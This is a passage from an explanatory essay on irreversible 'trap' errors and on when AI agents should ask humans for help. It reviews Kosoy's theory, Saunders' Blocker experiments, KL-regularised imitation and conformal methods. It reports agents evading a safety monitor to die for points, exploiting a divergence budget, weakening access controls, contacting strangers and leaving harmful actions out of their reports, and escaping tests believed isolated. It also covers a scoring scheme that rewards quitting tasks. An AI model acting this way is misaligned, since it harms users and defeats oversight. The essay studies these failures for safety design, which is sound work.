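where $s'$ is the next state. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the immediate reward drops out and $Q$ approaches a limit $Q^0(s,a)$, the expected long-run value of the next state. The trap-avoiding actions are

$$\mathcal{A}^0(s)=\arg\max_a Q^0(s,a).$$

An action avoids traps if it loses no long-run value compared with the best alternative. If every option is risky, the least damaging one counts as trap-avoiding. If one option is safe and loses no long-run value, an action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent harm is not trap-avoiding.

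Suppose a software agent takes one step per second and earns a reward of 1 per step. It deletes a database and earns nothing for the three days, or about 260,000 steps, that it takes to restore the backup. Its value after the deletion is $\gamma^{260{,}000}$, which approaches 1 as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the deletion is not a trap. Sending a clumsy email that permanently lowers its reward by one millionth per step is a trap. A sane advisor must therefore never send the email, although it may delete the database.

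A real deployment lasts a finite time. If this agent runs for one week, it loses 43% of its reward to the deleted database and less than one step's reward to the email.

The definition also misses traps when permanent failure is certain eventually. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking permanently at every step, whatever the agent does. Over an infinite run it is certain to break, so its long-run value is zero from the start. All actions have the same $Q^0$, and the definition does not count driving the machine into a wall as a trap. Strictly speaking, the same applies to the surgical patient, who would eventually have died even without a surgical mistake.

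In an online discussion, Kosoy herself pointed out another complication. If the agent doesn't know which of two buttons leads to Heaven and which to Hell, there are two possible worlds, each with a trap. But if a fair coin inside a single world decides where the buttons lead, both buttons have a long-run value of ½ and neither is a trap. The agent is just as likely to end up in Hell, but its regret is now zero. So whether an action is a trap depends partly on which uncertainty the designer attributes to the agent and which to the world.

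Kosoy's definition of a trap correctly distinguishes irreversible errors from irreparable ones. Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. Nobody can unbreak a vase, for example, but if a replacement is just as good, the long-run reward is the same, so the definition doesn't count the accident as a trap.

### The price of recoverable errors

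The theorem's regret bound accounts for the three-day outage through $t$, the fastest rate at which any state's value changes with the discount factor. Here $t$ is about 260,000. At discount factor $\gamma$, each state's value is within $(1-\gamma)t$ of its long-run value. Two states with the same long-run value can therefore differ in value by only a small multiple of $(1-\gamma)t$, which limits the harm from any mistake that isn't a trap.

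Kosoy relates $t$ to how quickly the effects of the starting state fade under the optimal policy. If those effects shrink by 1% per step, $t$ is at most about 200. It is far larger in worlds where damage takes days to repair, and the horizon that the regret bound requires grows in proportion to $t$. In the earlier example with ten hypotheses, a recoverable mistake wasted about nine steps and the bound required $4.6\times10^{12}$ steps. With three-day outages, it requires about $1.2\times10^{17}$ steps, or nearly four billion years at one step per second.

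For the machine that eventually breaks, $t$ is its expected lifetime, a million steps. The theorem still holds, but it treats wrecking the machine as a recoverable error, and its bound becomes useful only at horizons much longer than the machine would have lasted.

A developer of a real agent would do better to ask what share of the deployment a mistake could ruin. That measure can be defined without taking a limit, and it counts a long outage near the end of the run the same as a permanent one. But it doesn't sharply distinguish traps from other errors, and Kosoy's proof depends on that distinction because it allows the agent many recoverable errors and essentially no traps.

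### Why experience doesn't reveal the risk

An agent can learn from a recoverable error by making it, but by the time it learns that an action leads to a trap, it can no longer use that knowledge. Other agents could learn from its example, though only if they recognise their own situation as similar.

The agent also learns little from surviving. Plaut and colleagues assume that their agent never observes the probability of catastrophe, because in the real world one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. They note that an agent may sometimes detect a close call, but say that knowing the exact probability seems unrealistic.

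Suppose an agent has a risk of 1 in 10,000 at each of 10,000 independent steps. Its chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx 63\%.$$

In the other 37% of runs, the agent causes no catastrophe, and its record is identical to a perfectly safe agent's. To bring the risk of a catastrophe over a whole run down to 1%, the developer has to reduce the risk per step to about one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is this low, the developer needs about 300 complete runs, or three million steps, without a catastrophe, all under real deployment conditions.

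The product doesn't require independence if each factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe given that none has happened yet. But the total risk depends on how the risk is distributed. Suppose that one network in 10,000 has a flaw that makes it unsafe at every step, while the others are never unsafe. A randomly chosen network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsafe at any given step, but its chance of ever causing a catastrophe is also 1 in 10,000, not 63%. However, a company may deploy a million copies of the same network, and if that network is the flawed one, every copy will fail.

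### Teaching a network to block catastrophes

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train a deep reinforcement-learning agent without a single catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of an Atari game. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate these interventions, and it supervised the agent for the rest of training.

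The researchers defined the catastrophes themselves. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not die on the first level. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

With this method, the agent had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped a different agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the method reduced deaths fifty-fold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. But this is the same 1 in 10,000 risk as above, so if the risk were constant and independent across frames, the agent would more likely than not die within 10,000 frames.

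An earlier Road Runner Blocker failed in a more worrying way. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. But the agent had in effect been searching for the Blocker's mistakes, so a low error rate on ordinary play was weak evidence that the Blocker would keep preventing deaths.

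Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a penalty alone would be enough to prevent catastrophes. After the period of human oversight, the agent in this test lost a large amount of reward for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked it from causing one. Its catastrophe rate fell but never reached zero. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns new things. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers stopped its learning and made it always choose its most probable action, it attempted no more catastrophes. Kosoy's learner can't forget in this way, because it never restores a hypothesis it has removed.

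All the catastrophes in these experiments could be avoided at the last moment, so the supervisor only had to notice one coming, which didn't require being good at the game. In many real disasters, the fatal decision comes long before any visible danger, and a supervisor would need to understand the task much better to catch it.

### What the labour would cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

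$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, a person took 0.8 seconds per observation, one in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough. This comes to a little over four hours.

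Collecting examples of catastrophes takes longer as the agent becomes safer. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If an agent were this careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimate it would take at least a year, since an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the places where it could fall.

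They suggested that the person could take breaks while the agent was in familiar situations and return when it approached something new. They added that an algorithm for deciding when to call the person must never miss a new catastrophe. The later theorems on asking for help give conditions under which an agent can nearly achieve this, and the CoinRun experiments tested whether trained networks can do it in practice.

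The automated classifier that checks commands in Anthropic's coding agent does much the same job as the Blocker. It starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about what commands do, so nobody has to watch millions of frames. This removes much of the human labour, but the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

### Training with resets, deployment without them

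In ordinary Atari research, an agent can die millions of times without lasting harm because the game restarts. Developers can likewise train a software agent on disposable copies of a computer. Being able to start over makes training possible, but it also affects what the agent learns about damage.

Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of completing a task by five percentage points but has a 1% chance of wrecking the machine. If each task starts on a fresh machine, wrecking it loses at most one task, so the shortcut gains at least 0.04 tasks on average. On a machine with 1,000 more tasks to do, taking the shortcut once loses about ten tasks on average. An agent trained on fresh machines could learn to take the shortcut, and nothing in its training would show that it should stop when it moves to a machine that won't be replaced.

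The Road Runner agent is an extreme case. It had a reason to die because the game gave it another life.

Discounting also hides the difference between temporary and permanent harm. Saunders and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for their Pong and Road Runner agents. With that factor, an agent that goes 460 steps without reward loses 99% as much discounted reward as one that never receives reward again. The agent may learn to avoid both, but it has almost no incentive to learn which is permanent.

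A developer could give the agent a longer horizon and carry the damage from one training task over to the next. This would expose the agent to the lasting harm that traps cause, but each trap would end the useful part of a training run, so the developer would need many runs. Even then, the agent would learn only about the traps in its training environment.

Resets also work only if all the agent's effects stay inside the environment. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached real organisations from tests the companies believed were isolated. Restarting a test doesn't undo what the agent did outside it.

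### Exploring after an error

Language-model agents look for alternatives when something goes wrong, though they don't usually explore by choosing random actions. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent encounters an ordinary obstacle, such as a missing file or an unavailable web page. They call it an accidental meltdown when the agent responds with unsafe or harmful behaviour even though nobody has tried to mislead it.

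Of 2,000 runs with simulated errors, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. These included searching far beyond the task, contacting strangers and weakening access controls. The agents did not mention about half of these behaviours in their final reports.

Errors made runs two to three times as long as normal. Runs with a meltdown were significantly longer than other runs with errors, which Jha and colleagues interpret as a correlation between exploration and harm. This doesn't show that exploration causes harm, because a longer run also has more steps in which something can go wrong. But length can't explain the whole difference between runs with and without errors, since there were 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 with errors and 0.41 without.

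In a preliminary analysis, the simple remedy of stopping every run after a certain number of steps prevented meltdowns but greatly reduced the number of completed tasks.

The severity ratings don't measure whether an action was irreversible. Some actions, such as sending an unsolicited email, can't be undone, whereas the user could restore a changed setting. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often agents enter traps. It does show that an agent that behaves well while everything works can behave much worse when it meets an obstacle, which a test without obstacles would miss.

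### Learning cautiously without an advisor

If nobody is available to help, an agent can still decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has a trained policy and must decide, for each new input, whether to use it. If the agent abstains, it gets a reward of 0 and learns nothing. If it uses the policy, it gets a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large.

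Each input is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the origin represents a perfectly familiar situation, in which committing has a positive reward. The reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the agent knows that inputs near the origin can't be disastrous.

Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary. If very distant inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, an agent that always commits on its first input can have infinite expected regret. They also prove that caution isn't always enough. For example, in a run of 10,000 steps with $L=1$ and every input at distance 10,000, committing might earn 1 every time or lose 9,999 every time. If both are equally likely, trying once leads to an expected regret of about 5,000, and so does never trying. No algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in such cases.

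Their algorithm takes a middle course:

1. It draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin, where $T$ is the length of the run, and abstains on every input too far outside it.
2. It divides the ball into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
3. It commits on inputs in a cube until the average reward there is so low that, even allowing for noise and variation within the cube, committing must be harmful on average. From then on, it abstains in that cube.

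For a million steps in one dimension, the radius is about 14 and there are roughly 2,800 intervals. With $L=1$, no single mistake causes a loss of much more than 14.

If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret per step is of order

$$\frac{(L+\sigma^2)(\ln T)^{n+1}}{T^{1/(n+2)}}+\bar\nu(\ln T),$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards and $\bar\nu(r)$ is the probability that an input is at least $r$ from the origin. This goes to 0 as $T$ grows, but slowly. In one dimension, with $L+\sigma^2=1$ and constants ignored, the first term alone is 1.9 per step after a million steps. An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per step. After a billion steps, the term has fallen to 0.43.

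Liaw and Plaut's agent takes more risks in a longer run, because it can make up for a larger loss. The advisor-assisted agent of Plaut and colleagues becomes more careful, because it has to keep the total risk small. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every run, because a long enough run makes any given loss negligible. They suggest studying inescapable traps as an alternative.

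In the paper's model, no decision can trap the agent, because its choices don't affect later inputs. The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is plausible for an agent that processes invoices but not for a surgical robot mid-operation. And the agent must see the harm from a bad decision soon enough to stop repeating it. For example, a drug that harms patients only after years would look safe until then, whatever the input.

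### Do traps deserve this much attention?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had written about Kosoy's work, questioned her focus on traps. He thought it extremely unlikely that an AI system would take an irreversible catastrophic action by accident. He was much more worried about a system that works against people and takes such an action on purpose.

Kosoy replied that, from a suitable perspective, most intentional catastrophes also result from ignorance. For example, an agent might deliberately tamper with its own reward signal without knowing that the tampered signal no longer measures what its designers wanted. Her remedy, from her 2017 post on corruption, is for each hypothesis to treat states with a tampered signal as traps with zero reward.

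Her other example is a hypothesis that behaves like a schemer, predicting everything correctly until a crucial moment and then making a false prediction designed to lead the agent into disaster. At that moment, the false hypothesis and the true one predict different actions by the advisor, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's choice is evidence against the false hypothesis.

Shah answered that the agent must start with the right hypotheses, and that this seemed to be the main difficulty. He also asked whether the method is any safer than having a person review every action. Kosoy said the current version is more or less such a review, though a conservative one that needs less of the person's time. She hopes a later version will limit how far the agent's policy can depart from the advisor's, without dividing actions into permitted and forbidden.

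Her reply works for an agent that has several explicit hypotheses, one of them true. A network that has learned the wrong goal may contain no competing hypothesis. The CoinRun agent was ignorant in Kosoy's sense when it ran past the coin, but it had little or no internal sign of this.

Whether Shah's claim about accidents holds depends on the scale of harm. Agents in the *Agent Meltdowns* runs caused plenty of unintended harm, so accidents are clearly a problem for current agents. But no run came close to the kind of catastrophe Shah had in mind, and the runs don't show whether a far more capable system would cause one by mistake.

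Kosoy speculated that humanity survives mainly because its environment is favourable. On this view, a small group can rarely ruin everything, so history resembles episodic learning, with each human life as an episode. Another researcher objected that learning theory misdescribes how people avoid traps, because they do it by thinking. For example, people restricted the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have avoided nuclear war without needing to learn from earlier ones.

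Kosoy answered that she uses "learning" to mean only that the agent doesn't know its environment at the start. An agent with good beliefs needn't test a bad idea. She added that the world acted to protect the ozone layer only after some damage was apparent, so the ozone case is weak evidence about dangers that people must handle correctly the first time.

The other researcher then gave the example of an agent that assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial. If the agent uses posterior sampling, drawing one hypothesis at random and acting on it, it starts a war 5% of the time. This is a strong objection to posterior sampling on its own. The check in Kosoy's 2019 algorithm answers the objection if there is a sane advisor, because the agent would first notice that under its other hypotheses the advisor would never start a war.

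Reasoning can help an agent avoid dangers it has never experienced. Saunders and colleagues give the example of chemists, who know to avoid certain substances even if nobody has been exposed to them. This knowledge comes from safe experiments and a theory that connects them to the dangerous case. Such knowledge can make one of two possible worlds far more probable than the other, but if everything the agent knows fits both equally well, the agent can't work out which action is the trap by thinking further.

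Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what is dangerous, so they should be able to reason in this way, but they don't always do so when it matters. Jha and colleagues varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before acting and found that more reasoning did not reduce the rate of meltdowns.

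## What the theory can still tell designers of language-model agents

Even if more reasoning doesn't keep an agent away from harmful actions, its designers can build rules for asking an advisor for help into the software around it. The theorems suggest five such rules. None comes with a guarantee for a language-model agent, but the reason for each holds even without an exact posterior or perfect distances.

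A coding agent's task can show what the rules require in practice. The agent has to migrate a company's live customer database to a new structure. The customer table has a single column for phone numbers. The agent must copy the numbers into a new table, so that a customer can have more than one number, and then delete the old column. It has written a script that does both and could run it with one command. The last backup is from the previous night, so if the script fails to copy some of the numbers that customers entered today, deleting the column destroys them.

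### Ask before an irreversible action, not after an error

Kosoy's agent and Plaut and colleagues' agent both check an action after choosing it and before taking it. In the Heaven or Hell problem, a later check would be useless. An agent that waits to ask until it is stuck or gets an error message can recover only if it can still undo what it did, and deleting the column may not produce an error message.

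A designer can estimate roughly when an agent should ask by comparing the time a question takes with the time the answer could save. Suppose a question takes five minutes of an engineer's time, while reconstructing the lost numbers would take 200 hours. Asking is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 2,400 chance that the answer prevents the loss. For a change that an engineer could undo in ten minutes, the chance would have to be above 50%. An agent that uses the same threshold for every action, such as asking whenever it is less than 90% confident, asks too often about small edits and far too rarely about deletions.

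The software that passes the agent's commands to the database can enforce this rule. It holds back any command that deletes or overwrites live data until an engineer answers, and it requires the agent to explain what the command will change and how to undo it. In the migration, the agent can create the new table and copy the numbers without asking, because the old column stays intact, but it asks before deleting that column. It could also propose keeping the unused column for a month, by which time somebody would probably have noticed any missing numbers.

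Existing products use criteria other than reversibility to decide when an agent must ask permission. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Anthropic's coding agent needs permission to run shell commands, edit files, or read files outside its starting directory, unless the user has turned on automatic approval. Many of these actions are easy to reverse. People become less careful after seeing many harmless prompts, so a rule that ignores reversibility can make them review a harmful, irreversible command less closely.

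Models can recognize irreversible actions at least some of the time. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to withdraw all his Bitcoin to the address in a certain note, but the note contains two addresses. An agent that only had permission to quit noticed the ambiguity and sent the money to the first address anyway. With detailed instructions about when to quit, the agent reasoned that such transfers are irreversible, stopped, and asked which address was right.

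Kosoy's agent doesn't need a list of dangerous commands, because it asks about any action that the advisor might never take. A filter that uses such a list misses any command its author forgot to include, and it may miss a deletion inside a script with a harmless name.

### Treat what competent people do as evidence of safety

In both theorems, an action counts as safe in a situation if a competent advisor takes it there. In Plaut and colleagues' version, it also counts as safe in similar situations. An agent has reason to ask the advisor before taking an action without such a precedent.

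A company could apply this by logging the commands its engineers run and the circumstances in which they run them. Suppose the log shows that engineers have often created tables and copied data on the live database, but have deleted columns only after comparing the number of entries in the old and new tables and making a fresh backup. An agent's plan to delete a column straight after copying its data would have no precedent in the log, so the agent must either add the two missing steps or ask.

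It is tempting to train a model on the log and let the agent do whatever the model considers sufficiently probable. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show what can go wrong with a closely related method, which developers already use to train language models. They start with a base model that predicts human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase its reward, with a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

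$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\beta$ the base model's. If the base model assigns an action a probability of one in 1,000, an agent that always takes it pays $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If $\beta(a)$ is zero, the penalty is infinite.

If $\beta$ were the engineers' real policy, even a generous limit on the divergence would rule out anything they never do. But $\beta$ is only the designer's model of that policy, and a limited log can't justify giving any action a probability of exactly zero. The agent can therefore stay close to $\beta$ while its divergence from the engineers' real policy is infinite.

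Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem remains even for an ideal Bayesian imitator, whose prior covers every computable policy and gives higher probability to those with shorter programs. Every policy the engineers might be following has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then maximises reward. No past record can distinguish the two. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the twin's program is only slightly longer, say by $\Delta$ bits, so its prior probability is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to maximising reward while diverging from the imitator by a total of about $\Delta$ bits, almost regardless of how long it continues.

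The event could be the first migration on a 29th of February. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter used the same kind of twin to prove that their agent would be cautious in unprecedented situations, because that agent had to consider the worst case. Here the twin benefits the agent by reducing the penalty for extreme behaviour.

More training data barely helps, because it can only shrink the set of simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event still in that set grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

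They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the base model. They limited the agent's total divergence from the base model over a 256-token conversation to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns, after which the base model also predicted silence.

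With a budget of 10 nats, the agent was still often silent, though less consistently. That budget is enough for an agent to always do something the base model would do with a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Another language model compared the transcripts and preferred the base model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of cases and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

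The experiment tests only part of the theorem. The proof requires a behaviour that is simple because it is the best way to earn reward, but silence was simple for another reason. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the failure they predict. The experiment does show that a limited divergence from a model of people can permit behaviour that people hardly ever show. A company that uses this divergence to measure novelty could therefore miss an unprecedented migration.

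Their remedy is to use the pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model assigns to it. Suppose three equally plausible models of the engineers assign probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero to an immediate deletion. If the imitator used the average, 0.7%, an agent that always deletes immediately would incur a penalty of only about 5 nats. The pessimistic imitator uses the minimum, zero, so the penalty is infinite and the agent has to do something else or ask.

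If the engineers' true policy is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the engineers do, so any limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the engineers. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble may be a step toward one, though they are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

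In later work, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) move the pessimism into the agent's beliefs about rewards. The agent believes that rewards can be as low as some large negative number $-L$, although the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent used to high rewards then avoids untested schemes because it has a lot to lose. With $L=1000$ and a reliable reward of 0.9, a scheme that otherwise yields 1 is worth trying only if its chance of yielding $-L$ is below about 1 in 10,000. An agent that usually gets 0.1 would accept a risk nine times as high. Ebtekar and Cohen prove regret and safety guarantees for their agent but leave computable approximations to future work.

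*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers a more practical method. In RLHF, a network called a reward model scores the language model's answers, and it may overrate unfamiliar ones. The paper adjusts the reward model to be pessimistic. A language model trained on the adjusted scores did better without a KL penalty than with one, whereas the penalty was necessary with the ordinary scores. The method runs on real language models, but it was tested on answer quality, not on whether an agent asks before doing something irreversible.

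For the migration, the log is safer evidence than a model's estimate of what is in it. The agent can show the engineer the most similar past cases, and the engineer can see that none involved an immediate deletion. Without the proof, though, nobody knows whether two situations that look alike in the log are equally safe.

### Ask more readily in a longer deployment

Small risks add up, so both Kosoy's agent and Plaut and colleagues' agent are more careful when their designer sets them up for a longer run.

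A designer can start from the total risk the company accepts, such as 1% over the whole deployment, and divide it by the number of irreversible steps the agent will take. Each step may then carry a risk of 1 in 10,000 if there are 100 steps, or one in a million if there are 10,000. Steps by other copies of the agent count towards the same total.

If nobody knows how many steps there will be, the designer can allow the $n$th step a share $1/(n(n+1))$ of the total allowed risk. These shares never add up to more than 1, however long the deployment lasts. With a total of 1%, the first step may carry a risk of 0.5%, the tenth about 1 in 11,000 and the hundredth about 1 in a million. The agent must then either become more certain with experience or ask more often.

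Suppose the company uses the agent for a single migration and later plans to run the same script on the databases of 5,000 clients. The agent needs more confidence for the larger job than it did for the first database. It should ask again before starting, migrate a few databases first, and check the copied numbers before it continues.

The Mixtral experiment illustrates why a designer should limit the total divergence and not just the rate. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the total divergence the same, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent even more often. Once the agent had switched to silence, staying silent for the additional turns added almost no divergence. A per-token limit would be looser still in a long conversation. At 0.04 nats per token, an agent may diverge by about 10 nats over 256 tokens but by 400 nats over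 10,000.

This rule applies only to losses that the agent can't recover. When it can recover them, as in Liaw and Plaut's model, a longer run justifies more experiments. A coding agent with a long deployment ahead can reasonably experiment more on a test database while becoming stricter about the live one.

The thresholds in the theorems refer to exact probabilities or distances. No developer can check whether a language model's estimate of one in a million is accurate, so a real threshold must be cruder. For a longer deployment, the company could add to the list of commands the agent must ask about, require closer precedents, or have two engineers review each deletion.

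### Count requests and harm separately

The theorems bound regret and queries separately because an agent can easily do well on either alone. A score such as "tasks completed without intervention" favours an agent that never asks for help, even if it eventually destroys something.

The company could record how many questions the migration agent asks per 100 irreversible steps and, separately, how often engineers later find missing data or have to restore a backup. Engineers should also review a random sample of the steps the agent didn't ask about, since those are the steps where harm goes unnoticed.

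A drop in requests for help can look like improvement even when accuracy is falling. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) simulates a small model that hands a task to a larger one when its own signals suggest that it will fail. Shaikh then made a growing share of the failures look like successes. When that share reached 30%, accuracy had fallen from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the proportion of tasks handed over had fallen from 47% to 37%.

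The theory predicts that requests become rarer as the agent learns. For the imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities has a finite upper bound $S$. By Hölder's inequality, the expected number of requests in $T$ steps is then at most $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The bound on the expected share of steps with a request therefore falls as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many steps.

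The theory assumes that the agent learns from every answer. A language model with fixed parameters does not, so the software around it has to store the answers and supply them when they are relevant. For example, once an engineer has explained that the entry counts must match before a deletion, the agent should apply this to the next table without asking again. If it keeps asking, the memory isn't working. If it stops asking even about a type of database it has never seen, it is probably applying old answers too widely.

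Anthropic's internal figures are consistent with the prediction but don't confirm it. According to notes on its research by jc-aiwiki, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. But Anthropic also released new models in those months, which may have caused the decline without any agent learning from its advisor's answers. The success rate also doesn't measure harm.

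### Give the agent something safe to do when nobody answers

In the theorems, the advisor always answers at once, but a real engineer may be asleep. Plaut recommends that an agent act cautiously until help arrives, by doing nothing or following some other fallback policy. The software must never treat silence as approval. If it ran the deletion after ten minutes without a reply, the deletion would go ahead without review whenever the engineer was away.

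The quitting experiment of Bonagiri and colleagues tested stopping as a fallback. Each user request left out something important, and a language model simulated the tools in a way designed to provoke mistakes. The average safety gain of 0.40 points from the detailed instruction hides wide differences between models (both scores run from 0 to 3):

| Model | Safety, no option to quit | Safety, detailed instruction | Helpfulness, no option to quit | Helpfulness, detailed instruction | Tasks quit |
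|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The shorter instruction, which only mentioned the option to quit, had little effect on some models. GPT-5 quit less than 1% of tasks with it, and its safety score fell slightly. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents strongly tend to finish a task unless the instructions clearly require otherwise.

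Claude 4 Sonnet could quit 72% of its tasks and remain almost as helpful because its helpfulness was only about 1 out of 3 to begin with. The tasks were hard to complete properly without more information. In ordinary work, where most requests are clear, quitting as often would reduce helpfulness much more.

The scoring also favours stopping. An agent that takes no risky action gets the full 3 points for safety, so quitting at the start earns the maximum. If every task that Claude quit earned 3 points, those tasks account for 2.17 of its 2.22 average. Nearly all of the gain may therefore come from stopping rather than from more careful work on the remaining tasks.

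The detailed instruction contained two exceptions that a designer should keep. The agent was not to quit if another action was definitely safe, or if it could safely gather more information first. In the migration, it could compare the two tables without changing either, which might settle the question before the engineer wakes up.

The agent must be able to stop safely, which may not be possible partway through a migration. If it has already switched the company's website to the new table but copied only half of the numbers, stopping leaves many customers without a number. Before it starts, the agent should therefore order its steps so that the website works after each one, or plan to run them as a single transaction, which the database cancels completely if it doesn't finish.

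Liaw and Plaut's theorem for agents without an advisor assumes that such a fallback exists. For a coding agent, someone has to build and test the fallback, and if the agent stops, the migration is still incomplete.

### Guarantees for large models

Some methods do offer a weaker mathematical guarantee for agents that use large language models. In an early example from robotics, *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023), a language model lists several possible next steps and gives each a probability. The robot keeps the steps whose probability is above a threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot takes it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

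The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose the designer has 999 tasks and knows the right step in each. For each task, the designer records the probability that the model gave to the right step, then uses the tenth lowest of these 999 values as the threshold. In a new task, the robot then keeps the right step with a probability of at least 99%, because the new value is equally likely to fall into any position among the other 999.

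The guarantee holds even if the model is poorly calibrated, though the agent will then keep more options and ask for help more often. But the new task must resemble a random draw from the same pool as the test cases, and the person must choose correctly. For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues apply the method to entire sequences, so the 99% guarantee covers the whole plan.

This guarantee has two weaknesses for the migration. It limits how often the agent misses the right step, but not how much harm a miss does, so the remaining 1% could include every migration that would destroy data. A stricter limit also needs many more examples. To limit misses to 1 in 10,000, the company would need at least 9,999 past migrations with known answers. With fewer, the method has to keep every option, so the agent always asks.

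Later versions relax the assumption about the pool. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao et al., 2024) adjusts the threshold during deployment, using answers from an expert who responds only some of the time. The long-run share of misses then approaches the target even if the tasks change, but the agent can still make a fatal mistake on the first new task.

Shaikh's preprint concerns a small model that can hand its work to a stronger one while it is still writing an answer. At each step $t$ of at most $T$, it estimates the probability $B_t$ that its finished answer will be right. Let $q$ be the stronger model's probability of being right, $h$ the cost of a handover, $k$ the cost of each further step and $W$ the cost of a wrong answer. If the only alternatives are to hand over now or to finish alone, the model should hand over when

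$$B_t < q-\frac{h}{W}+\frac{(T-t)\,k}{W}.$$

In Shaikh's simulation, where $q=0.9$, $h=0.15$, $W=1$, $k=0.002$ and $T=40$, this threshold falls from 0.83 at the first step to 0.75 at the last. The small model succeeds on 60% of tasks, so the rule hands over many tasks immediately. The best policy accounts for the evidence that each further step provides, so it hands over early only if $B_t$ is below a threshold that rises from 0.02 to 0.08. It achieves 96.0% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for the simpler rule.

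Shaikh proves that the policy with the lowest expected cost is always a threshold of this form, though the threshold may change from step to step. When the model uses the formula above with an estimate of $B_t$, its expected extra cost is at most $W$ times the average error of the estimate. The proof that a threshold is best assumes that the signals at different steps are independent given whether the answer will be right, which Shaikh acknowledges is false for real text. The analysis also assumes that the stronger model is equally reliable on all tasks.

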